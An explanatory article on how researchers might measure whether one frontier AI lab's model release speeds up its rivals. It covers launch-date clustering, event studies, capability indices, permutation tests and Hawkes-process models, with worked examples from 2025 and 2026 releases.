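# Measuring How Competitors Respond to Frontier AI Releases: Launch Timing, Event Studies and the Problem of Causal Acceleration

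## The question and the data used to study it

A frontier lab is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the highest capability available at the time. A release is the date on which a lab makes a model available to customers, which can be weeks or months after its own staff began using it. Releases by different labs often fall close together. In July 2026 four labs launched leading models within eight days, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, OpenAI and Meta followed within two days with GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1, and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Research on competitive response asks whether one launch provokes the next, and in particular whether one lab's release makes its rivals develop AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

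The answer matters because safety research takes time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, safety knowledge builds up each month, so slower labs know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it, but they also spend longer exposed to the dangers of the systems they already run. With Gan's numbers, racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, and a common rule on research effort would extend this to 69 months. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. These figures describe a scenario in which Gan assumes the strength of the competitive response instead of measuring it, by taking the racing speed as given and setting the labs'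 sensitivity to competition at whatever value reproduces that speed.

The question matters most for labs that describe themselves as safety-focused, of which Anthropic is the best known. Critics argue that when such a lab releases a leading model, it pushes its rivals to move faster, which leaves less time for safety work. Defenders reply that the rivals were already moving as fast as they could, or would have faced the same pressure from someone else. They also argue that a lab needs leading models to study the most serious risks and to influence how the industry handles them.

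### Four signals of a response

Outsiders cannot observe a lab's research speed directly, so they rely on four kinds of evidence, some of which track it much more closely than others.

Launch dates are the easiest data to collect. They record when a company chose to release a model, usually to the day. They are only loosely related to research progress, because a lab can delay or rush the release of a finished model (retiming) without changing when it built the model.

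Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn and how heavily they discount those earnings. If a company's shares fall after a rival's launch, investors probably expect smaller profits. Inferring a change in research speed from that fall requires guessing how the company's managers will react, since they might spend more on research or less.

The usual measure of product prices is the list price per million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, but list prices rarely change. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the list price of a closed model changed in only 4.8 percent of the months it was on sale. Over the same period, the quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of capability, fell by about 71 percent a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money.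 In the July 2026 launches, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $1.04 per test task against $2.75, so nearly the same capability became much cheaper even if no lab cut a list price. A lab that does cut its prices has responded to competition, but it may not have changed its research.

Among a lab's possible responses to a rival's launch, moving engineers or computing power onto its next model comes closest to evidence of acceleration, because it changes an input to research. The move could still speed research up or slow it down, since people who join a hurried product launch may leave longer-term research behind. Outsiders also see such moves far less often than they see launches or prices.

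### Defining the effect

Take one rival, Lab B, and some level of capability, c. The acceleration that Lab A's release causes is

acceleration(c) = T₀(c) − T₁(c)

where T₁(c) is the date on which B reaches level c given that A released its model, and T₀(c) is the date on which B would have reached it had A not done so. B "reaches" the level when it first has such a model internally, on sale or not. A result of 30 days means that the release brought B forward by a month. Zero means no effect on development, and a negative number means that the release slowed B down. The answer can differ from one level to the next: B might rush its next model and then be late with the one after.

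In Gan's model, a lab that devotes 25 percent of its computing power to capability research takes 22.1 months to get through the modelled period, and a lab that devotes 50 percent takes 18. If a rival's release caused a lab to increase its share from 25 to 50 percent, the release would have accelerated that lab by 4.1 months by the end of the period. Doubling the share saves less than half the time, partly because computing power keeps growing and the slower lab has more of it by the later stages.

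In practice nobody can do this subtraction, because Lab A did release its model and T₀ belongs to a world where it did not. Researchers call that world the counterfactual, and every estimate of acceleration includes an estimate of it. Even T₁, which belongs to the actual world, is hard to determine, because labs seldom announce when they first had a model working internally.

Launch dates alone don't show whether one lab's release sped up another lab's development. In an example with invented dates, Lab A launches a model on 1 March and Lab B launches an equally capable one on 11 March. In the first case, B finished its model on 20 February and had fixed the launch date in January, so T₀ and T₁ are both 20 February and the effect is zero. In the second, B finished on 20 February and planned to launch in April, but moved the date forward when it saw A's model. B responded to the release, but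 the effect on development is still zero. In the third, B heard in December that A's model was coming, put extra chips on its own training run, and finished on 5 March instead of 5 May, an acceleration of 61 days. In all three cases, an outsider sees B launch ten days after A. In the third case, B also reacted before A's release, so a study limited to what B did after 1 March would miss that reaction.

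### Confounders, control groups and permutation tests

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, making them move together even if neither affects the other. For example, a new generation of chips that reaches several labs in the same quarter can bring all their launches forward at once. Confounding can also affect financial studies. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studies interest rates around AI releases and points out that a causal reading requires release dates to be unrelated to anything else that would move those rates.

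The standard remedy is a control group of cases that resemble the ones under study but were not exposed to the supposed cause, such as patients given a placebo in a drug trial. Every AI lab heard about GPT-5, so none can serve as a control for its release. Researchers can instead compare the weeks that follow a rival's release with quiet periods, but hardly any quiet periods are left. Zhang and colleagues followed the best-selling models of four developers and counted between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rival models over the life of each. Across their whole dataset, they could pair a model with a comparable rival release 9,306 times, but found only 310 four-week windows without such a release. They concluded that a comparison with quiet windows could not support their argument.

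A permutation test deals with a narrower worry, that a pattern arose by chance. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use one to judge whether bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices, moved unusually around 30 AI release dates. The steps are simple:

1. Measure the average movement around the real dates.
2. Replace the real dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and measure again.
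3. Repeat the second step 5,000 times.
4. See how far out the real result lies among the random ones. If very few of the random sets produce a movement as large, chance is a poor explanation.

The restriction to calendar years matters because releases have become more frequent. Of the 30 dates in the sample, 16 fall in 2025, compared with seven in 2024, six in 2023 and only one in 2022. Dates drawn evenly from the whole period would not reflect this increase.

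The test assumes that labs do not speed up their next release in response to a rival's, as Andrews and Farboodi note. This is a minor technical problem for their study of bonds, and they add a second test that keeps the release dates in their real order and shifts the bond data backwards and forwards in time. In a study of launch dates, however, whether labs act independently is the question being studied. Random dates then show what unconnected schedules would look like, and a significant result means that the real schedules were connected somehow. It does not distinguish labs that react to each other from labs that react to the same new chips.

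### The data sources and their limits

**Release calendars.** Every study of launches starts with a list of release dates, and the lists differ. Andrews and Farboodi include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these four labs appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Björkegren lists 47 models, of which 23 have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases from frontier providers, which it takes to include Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 from other companies. The set of frontier labs also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis counted two labs with a model scoring above 50 on its index in early June 2026 and six in mid-July, and Google was not one of the six. A longer list makes it more likely that a launch will fall within ten days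 of another company's by chance.

A model's release date can be ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's model identifier gives 20 June 2024, but Anthropic's announcement is dated 21 June, and xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream two days before the date on its own post. A more serious problem is that news of a release can arrive before or after the release date. The evaluation group METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Björkegren reports that prices on a prediction market for GPT-5's release week began to move four days before the launch. He also gives an example of a delayed reaction, the Nvidia sell-off of 27 January 2025, which press reports attributed to a DeepSeek model released a week earlier.

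**Capability indices.** Dating when a lab reached capability level c requires a scale on which c means the same thing for several years. Individual tests stop distinguishing between models sooner than that, because models come to score close to 100 percent on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines 41 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates how hard each test is from the models that have taken more than one. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model, and so can the date on which a lab appears to have crossed a given level. Epoch AI requires at least four test results per model and warns that developers can tune models to particular tests. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the index, funded the paper behind the method,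 and some of its staff co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

The other widely used scale is the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of nine tests. The company changes the tests often. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026 alone. When version 4.0 appeared, the news site The Decoder reported that the best score dropped from 73 to 50, so a single line through the published scores would wrongly suggest that the leading models had suddenly got worse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating their own scale from the individual test results. Both indices also usually capture a capability only after a lab has released or described the model that has it, a deeper limit that a new scale does not remove.

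OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer through one connection, so a customer can switch supplier by changing a line of text. It publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues used archived copies of its pages to rebuild a weekly record from February 2024, when the platform handled 12 billion tokens a week, to October 2026, when it handled 164 trillion. This is the most detailed public view of customers moving between labs, but it covers an unusual group of them. It leaves out large firms with negotiated contracts and the labs' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm a16z, adds that the data also exclude models running on customers' own machines. It also cautions that customers often pay less than the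 list price, because the platform charges less for text that a model has recently processed.

Stock and bond prices are available every trading day without the labs' cooperation. Through 2025, however, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so studies use the stock prices of related companies, such as Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia. Andrews and Farboodi chose US Treasury bonds because they have no direct connection with any AI company. Their prices reflect what investors think about the economy as a whole and don't isolate investors' views of a particular rival lab. Both stock and bond prices also respond to much other news, and releases are now so frequent that a single trading day often falls close to several of them.

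Evidence on staffing comes mostly from internal messages that employees leak to the press, and from memos and blog posts that executives publish. Of the sources described here, only these may include a manager's reason for a change, for example that a team must drop its current project because a competitor has pulled ahead. They don't form a time series, however, because outsiders see only the memos that someone wanted them to see and never learn how many reorganisations took place without a public memo. Managers who want staff to work faster also have reason to mention a rival, even if the rival isn't why the plan changed.

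## What counts as acceleration and what only looks like it

A lab that changes its plans because of a rival's launch has four main options, and only some of them speed up development.

Retiming means launching a finished or nearly finished model early. The lab gives up whatever it wanted the extra weeks for, such as adding server capacity or polishing its marketing campaign.

A lab can also launch an existing model earlier by shortening its testing, but this means fewer checks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A rival's release that prompts this can make AI riskier without speeding up its development.

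Diversion means moving people, chips or money from a lab's other projects to its next model, as OpenAI did in its "code red" of December 2025. The lab may then actually finish that model earlier, but the move sets back whatever lost the resources, which could be an unrelated product, safety research or the model after next.

Lasting acceleration requires the lab to invest more in total, or to find a better way of working, so that it reaches every later level of capability sooner. Critics of frontier releases worry most about this response, and it's the slowest to show up in public data.

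### A launch that moves by three weeks

Suppose Lab B plans to launch models on 22 April, 2 September and 13 January, each seven weeks after the model is finished. Lab A then releases a strong model, and Lab B launches its first model on 1 April, three weeks early. The table gives invented dates for what might happen next.

| What Lab B does | First launch | Second launch | Third launch |
|---|---|---|---|
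| Keeps to its original plan | 22 April | 2 September | 13 January |
| Retimes the launch or shortens testing | 1 April | 2 September | 13 January |
| Diverts staff from later models | 1 April | 30 September | 10 February |
| Makes a one-off gain in development | 1 April | 12 August | 23 December |
| Does faster research from then on | 1 April | 22 July | 11 November |

An outsider can't tell these responses apart in April, but the second launch helps distinguish them. If B only retimed its first model, launching it three weeks early, the second launch keeps its original date and the wait between them grows from 19 weeks to 22. If B made a one-off gain in development, the wait stays at 19 weeks and every later launch is also three weeks early. If B's research became faster, the wait shrinks to 16 weeks, so the first launch is three weeks early, the second six and the third nine.

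Even a full set of later launch dates leaves some doubt about whether B developed its models faster. B could permanently cut the time between finishing a model and launching it from seven weeks to four. Every launch would then come three weeks early, as in the fourth row, even though B had not developed its models any faster. But B can't launch a model before finishing it, so a shorter wait can account for at most seven weeks. If the third launch comes nine weeks early, at least two of those weeks must come from faster development.

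Launch dates also don't show whether a lab retimed a release or shortened its testing. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how long outside evaluators had the model, which tests the lab ran and how often it had to repair safeguards after launch. They also need the lab's original plan, the first row of the table. Labs rarely publish it, so researchers usually guess it from the lab's earlier launches.

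An early launch may itself affect the next model. It brings in revenue and user feedback sooner, which could help, but serving customers takes up chips the lab could have used for training. The second row of the table assumes these effects cancel out.

### Three hard cases

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on the social network X for what it offered at its price. He promised "much better models" and ended his post with "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025).

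Statements like this are valuable because they come from the person in charge and name the rival, but Altman was talking about release dates. Windows Central reported that he also planned to continue with OpenAI's existing research roadmap, and BGR guessed that the releases included o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, three days after the post and eleven days after R1's release. That is too little time to build a frontier model, so if R1 affected o3-mini's date at all, OpenAI probably retimed the release or shortened testing.

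OpenAI may still have sped up its later models. The next major one, GPT-5, came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI has drawn through record-setting reasoning models. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because OpenAI made ten of the 13 models behind the line, and eleven of the 13 came out after R1. The line therefore mostly describes what happened after R1 and can't be used to estimate what OpenAI would have done without it.

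A second difficulty is that labs hold some models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. If one such lab finished a model in January, used it for its own research, and launched it in July, a week after a rival's release, outsiders would see a fast response and a sudden jump in capability, and would date the jump six months too late. Outsiders could also miss real acceleration if a lab responded to a rival by training a stronger model that it never launched.

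Secrecy also delays rivals' responses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In one version, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts.

OpenAI's safety rules of April 2025 are a third case, because they provide for a response in advance. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. The rules themselves, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), set out conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then adjust its safeguards for the type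 of capability concerned, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

Whether such a change would accelerate development depends on how dangerous the model is. For capabilities that OpenAI rates "High", such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, most safeguards have to be in place before launch. Relaxing them could bring a launch forward without speeding up development, much as shortened testing does. For "Critical" capabilities, such as fully automated AI research, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Relaxing that requirement could end a halt early, in which case the rival's release would have accelerated development.

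A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement, so a rival's launch could sway an ordinary decision towards deployment without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

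Evidence that labs have cut testing because of a particular rival is much weaker. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. No single release explains a change spread over the two years from GPT-4 to the new framework. It could reflect general competitive pressure, or OpenAI could have become faster at testing.

### Converting index points into months

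To compare a rival's progress with the dates in these examples, researchers have to turn differences in capability into time. Epoch AI found that the record score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The conversion is

months = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points gained per year)

so a lead of 5 points is worth 12 × 5 ÷ 14, or about 4.3 months.

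The answer depends heavily on the rate. The record among older, non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 5 points would take 10 months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the recent rate at about 15 points a year, which gives 4 months.

Progress may have sped up again since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The 14-point line extended to that week gives 168, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend. That is unusual but not conclusive, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new record at that date is about 164 to 174.

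In mid-2025 these ranges extended about three points either side of the line, or two to three months. A three-week acceleration, like the one in the table, would raise a lab's score on a given date by only 0.8 points, which is too small to detect. Scores also change between editions of the index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 164 points, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166, a difference of seven weeks at the usual rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI has also changed the statistical model behind the index to estimate its uncertainty better. Researchers who compare two labs should therefore take both scores from the same edition.

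A single index can also hide that a model leads in one area and trails in another. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind it in software engineering. If OpenAI then improved its models faster in coding than in mathematics, the overall index might barely show it.

One can avoid choosing a rate by looking up when the leaders had a follower's current score. Mantell and Stewart do this for cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

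A lead in months differs from the time a rival needs to catch up, however researchers calculate the lead. A lab that is 5 points behind and gains 20 points a year will reach the leader's present score in three months. If the leader keeps gaining 14 points a year, the lab will need ten months to draw level.

### Why a shrinking lead need not be a response

If releases spur rivals, a lab that pulls ahead should soon lose its lead. To measure how quickly this happens, Zhang and colleagues tracked 22 developers from March 2024 to October 2026, comparing each one's best released model with the average for the five leading developers. In 47 cases, a developer's own release improved its position by at least 0.15 standard deviations, a unit based on how much capability varies among the models on sale.

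The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release. It fell to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. Since the frontier advanced by 1.06 standard deviations a year, the developers' advantage shrank from nearly six months to just under four, and then to a little over two.

The central estimate is that a gain halves in about 11 months, but the 90 percent interval runs from six months to four years. When Zhang and colleagues counted only jumps of at least 0.25 standard deviations, 36 cases remained, and the interval included the possibility that gains don't decay. Not every gain is a "lead" in the usual sense, because a developer that jumps from far behind the average to slightly behind it also counts.

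A more precise estimate still wouldn't show that rivals had reacted. Two labs could improve at the same speed and ignore each other completely. If one launched its models in January and July and the other in April and October, the first would take the lead every January and lose it every April because the labs launch at different times of year.

Selecting cases with large jumps adds to the effect, because it favors models that had an unusually successful training run or whose test scores overstated their ability. A developer's next model is unlikely to be as lucky. Zhang and colleagues control for anything that affects all developers in the same month, such as a general rise in scores, but this doesn't remove the effect of luck or of staggered launches.

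The speed at which a lead shrinks therefore reflects both rivals' ordinary progress and any extra effort they make. It limits how long a lab can expect to benefit from one strong release, which is a different and easier question than whether the release accelerated rivals.

### Why falling behind can slow a lab down

The argument that releases accelerate rivals usually assumes that a lab tries harder when it falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh point to a line of economic theory, going back to the 1980s, in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind can become discouraged instead.

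Zhang and colleagues work out what this could mean for AI labs, using their estimates of how customers choose between models. In their model, a small improvement in capability raises a lab's market share in proportion to

s × (1 − s)

where s is the share it already has. The product is small when s is small, because few customers are close to choosing the lab, and it is largest when s is one half. Take a lab with 27 percent of the market. If it falls 0.3 standard deviations behind its rivals, or about three and a half months, its share drops to 14 percent, and the return on further improvement drops by almost 40 percent. If it moves ahead by the same distance, its share rises to 46 percent and the return rises by about a quarter.

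Once the model includes a cost of investment, a lab 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 ahead keeps up with the frontier. A rival's release would then slow the trailing lab, so acceleration would be negative.

Real labs seem less easily discouraged. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was 6 points below the record on Epoch AI's index, or about five months behind, but Meta had launched two improved versions by early August. The calculation covers only the profits from current models, in a marketplace where switching is easy. A lab that expects much larger profits from future AI, or fears losing its best researchers, has good reason to keep investing even when it is behind.

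Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because they assume that development has no direct cost. In their model, capabilities that outpace safety research can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low enough, each firm develops at full speed whatever the other does, so one firm's advance can't speed up the other. This formalises the defence that rivals were already going as fast as they could. At higher risk, there is an equilibrium in which the leader sometimes pauses, but the firm behind still develops at full speed, however large the gap.

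Labs can also react to each other's launches without any change in the pace of research. Zhang and colleagues show this in a second, simpler model, where two labs each decide every month whether to pay for a new release or wait. When releases are cheap, each lab launches one or two months after the other, and they keep swapping the lead. The research frontier in this model advances at a fixed speed, so the rivalry does not accelerate research.

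### Competitive pressure and learning

The responses discussed so far come from pressure. A release threatens a rival's customers, investors or reputation, and so changes what the rival wants to do. A release can also change what the rival knows. It may show that an approach works, which saves others months of work on alternatives, or it may reveal how to do it.

DeepSeek's R1 probably affected different labs in different ways. DeepSeek published the model along with a research paper, and BGR reported that, according to the paper, training had cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on o1. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models since September 2024, so it learned little from R1 about whether they could work, though it may have learned something about how cheaply they could be built. A lab without a reasoning model got a working example and a description of how to build one.

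Rivals may have learned more from OpenAI's first reasoning models. Within six months of their launch, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released reasoning models, and the record on Epoch AI's index had begun to rise more than twice as fast. If those three labs took up the idea because OpenAI had shown that it worked, this was a much larger acceleration than changing the date of any launch. But they may already have been working on it. Google released a reasoning model on 21 January 2025, one day after DeepSeek's R1, and must have built it beforehand. If Google had released it a month later, it could easily have been mistaken for a response to R1.

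The gap between open and closed models raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the best open-weight model was 0.76 standard deviations (almost nine months) behind the frontier in early 2024 and 0.39 (four and a half months) behind in spring 2026. Developers of open models may have learned from the leaders' releases. They may also have bought more chips or hired better researchers, which would narrow the gap even if they had learned nothing from those releases.

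Pressure and learning should have different observable effects. Pressure should be strongest on labs that compete for the same customers, and a price cut can create it without revealing any new technique. Learning should speed up labs that lacked the idea but not those that already had it, and the labs that learned it should use it in their next models. A research paper can cause this kind of speedup even if it comes from a group that sells nothing.

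The acceleration from learning one idea is also limited. If a rival would have found a method on its own in four months, learning it today speeds the rival up by at most about four months, unless the head start leads to further discoveries. Competitive pressure, by contrast, can keep accelerating the labs for as long as they compete.

The distinction affects what a cautious lab should do. Keeping a model off the market reduces the pressure on rivals, but they still learn from it if the lab publishes the results. If the lab sells the model but keeps the method secret, rivals still learn that such a model can be built, and they still lose customers.

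## Clustering of launch dates

If releases provoke rivals, labs should launch soon after each other more often than they would on separate schedules. This clustering would not show acceleration, since labs could also produce it by shifting their launch dates. It is also hard to establish, because labs now launch so many models that many will fall close together by chance.

### Launches at a constant rate

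The simplest model of unconnected labs, a Poisson process, assumes that rivals launch at a constant average rate of λ per week, and that one launch makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one rival launched in the previous w weeks is then

1 − e^(−λw)

and half of all waits since the last rival launch are shorter than 0.69 ÷ λ weeks.

Zhang and colleagues count 30 frontier versions released between February 2024 and May 2026, meaning models among the most capable tenth of those on sale when they appeared. Anthropic made eight of them, and the median one came one week after a rival's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Anthropic keeps its position partly by responding to rivals, but they don't work out how short a gap chance alone would produce. As an illustration, the calculation below uses their figures to make a rough estimate of that gap.

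The other 22 versions appeared over about 116 weeks, so λ is 22 ÷ 116, or 0.19 a week, and the expected median wait is about 3.7 weeks. For the actual median to be one week, at least four of Anthropic's eight versions must have come within a week of a rival's. At this rate, each version has a 17 percent chance of doing so. If the eight launches are independent, the chance that four or more do is about 3.5 percent.

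That would be moderately strong evidence if the dates were exact, but the data give only the week of each launch. If a rival launched on a Monday and Anthropic on the Friday of the following week, the launches were 11 days apart but appear as one week apart in the data. Allowing a window of two weeks raises the chance from 3.5 percent to 22 percent.

The launch rate also rose over the period, which makes short gaps more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals launched seven versions in the first 58 weeks and 15 in the rest of the period, while Anthropic launched two and then six. Most of Anthropic's launches would then fall in the busier half, when a rival is more likely to have launched just before.

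| Window counted as "one week" | Rivals' launch rate | Chance of at least four out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Constant | 3.5% |
| 1.5 weeks | Constant | 11% |
| 2 weeks | Constant | 22% |
| 1 week | Roughly doubles halfway | 5.4% |
| 2 weeks | Roughly doubles halfway | 31% |

The result also depends on what counts as a launch. If Anthropic released its eight versions on six occasions, there were only six independent launches, and the probability that at least three of them would fall within a week of a rival's is 7 percent. Björkegren avoids double counting by treating a release with several model sizes as one event.

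The comparison also depends on which releases count as "frontier". In another part of their paper, covering almost the same period, Zhang and colleagues use 62 frontier versions, about twice as many. If rivals released the same proportion of those, the expected median wait would be 1.8 weeks instead of 3.7, and a one-week gap would be unremarkable. Anthropic's median gap might also be different on that count.

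### Rates that vary by lab and season

No lab launches at a constant rate. A better model of unconnected labs gives each its own pace and lets all of them speed up and slow down together:

λᵢ(t) = aᵢ × s(t)

Here λᵢ(t) is lab i's launch rate at time t, aᵢ is its average rate, and s(t) is a seasonal factor that averages 1 and rises above 1 in busy months. The labs still don't respond to each other, but their launches cluster in the busy months. If s(t) is 2 for a month, rivals launch an average of 0.38 frontier versions a week instead of 0.19, and the chance that at least one of them launched in the past week rises from 17 to 32 percent.

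Launch dates cluster in the data. Under a looser standard that counts the most capable quarter of models, Zhang and colleagues find that new versions appear at a rate of 0.54 a week. If launches were independent, 42 percent of weeks would have at least one. Only 24 percent do, so the versions must arrive in clumps, with an average of more than two in each week that has any. Some of these clumps come from a single lab that launches several models at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. Researchers would have to count such launches as one before drawing conclusions about rivals.

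A permutation test can account for seasons without modelling them explicitly. One version holds the rivals' dates fixed, shifts Anthropic's whole calendar by one to eight weeks in either direction, and recalculates the median gap for each shift. Moving the calendar as a block preserves the spacing between Anthropic's own launches, and the eight-week limit keeps them in roughly the right season. The test is less precise because there are only 16 alternative positions. Even if the real calendar gives the shortest median gap, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 17, or about 6 percent.

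### A model in which launches trigger launches

To estimate a response, and not just reject independence, researchers need a model that contains one. The natural candidate is the Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, where each shock temporarily raises the chance of another. In its basic form, events raise the rate of further events of the same kind, which is why statisticians call it self-exciting. For AI labs, the useful version lets each launch raise the rates of the other labs:

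λᵢ(t) = aᵢ × s(t) + Σ α β e^(−β(t − tₖ))

The sum runs over every launch by a rival before time t. The terms are:

- aᵢ × s(t), the rate at which lab i would launch anyway, given the season;
- tₖ, the date of the rival's launch number k, so that t − tₖ is the time since then;
- α, the average number of launches by lab i that one rival launch directly triggers;
- β, the speed at which the effect fades, which halves every 0.69 ÷ β weeks.

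For example, suppose rivals' launches triggered half of Anthropic's eight launches. Anthropic's ordinary rate would be 4 ÷ 116, or 0.034 a week, and α would be 4 ÷ 22, or 0.18. If the effect halved every week, a rival's launch would at first raise Anthropic's rate from 0.034 to 0.16. The rate would fall to 0.10 after one week and 0.07 after two, if no other rival launched in the meantime. Even if rivals had triggered all eight launches, α could not exceed 8 ÷ 22, or 0.36.

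Researchers fit the model twice, once with α fixed at zero and once with α free to vary, each time finding the values that make the observed dates most probable. They then simulate thousands of calendars with α set to zero and check how often freeing α improves the fit by at least as much as it did on the real dates. Five labs form 20 ordered pairs, and 30 launches are too few to estimate α separately for each pair, so all pairs would have to share one value.

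The estimate depends heavily on how quickly s(t) can change. If it can vary only from quarter to quarter, the model will attribute every cluster of launches within a fortnight to rivals' reactions. Letting it vary weekly means that s(t) will also absorb real reactions. More data from the same labs would not settle which choice is right.

The basic model also cannot represent retiming. In a Hawkes process, a triggered launch is an additional launch, whereas a lab that brings a launch forward by three weeks leaves a gap at the original date. A realistic version would lower a lab's launch rate after each of its own launches, since the lab has just released the model it had ready.

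The order of launches can help distinguish reactions to rivals from common causes. If Anthropic reacts to rivals and they don't react to Anthropic, the time from a rival's launch to Anthropic's next one should be shorter than the time from Anthropic's launch to the next rival's. A common cause, such as a holiday or a new chip, would usually shorten both. Zhang and colleagues report only how long after its rivals Anthropic launched, so their figure isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

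Another problem is that the model assumes labs react only after a launch, although they often know one is coming. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes users who searched an OpenAI employee's post for clues to the next model's launch date, some of them using numerology. Rivals have better sources, and if a lab hurries to launch before a competitor, it appears in the data as the leader and the competitor as the one that responded.

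### Dense episodes

Studies of release dates usually use the date of the announcement on the lab's website, as Björkegren does. Press reports can be off by a day. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* puts one of the launches below on a Wednesday, but the launch date, 5 February 2026, was a Thursday. 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时*, an article from a Chinese business site, dates GPT-6 Astra to 4 September because it was already the next morning in Beijing when the model was released.

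| Date | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 17 November 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |
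| 2 September 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 2 September 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

In late 2025, four labs launched models within 13 days, and OpenAI launched another 17 days later, after an internal "code red". In September 2026, four labs launched models within three days. According to 钛媒体, Meta's model overtook Google's on the Artificial Analysis index within five hours. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch began a phased rollout, so even an exact launch date does not establish when most customers got the model.

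Episodes like these are weak evidence on their own, because people notice them for having many launches close together. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, an analysis of a public release tracker, counts 84 releases by ten large labs in 2025. If those launch dates had been random, about four weeks of the year, or 8 percent, would have contained four or more releases.

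The September launches look even less surprising given how often the labs release models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks, and Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's fourth Spark in five months. At its current pace, Google would release a new Flash in about two weeks out of five, regardless of what Anthropic did.

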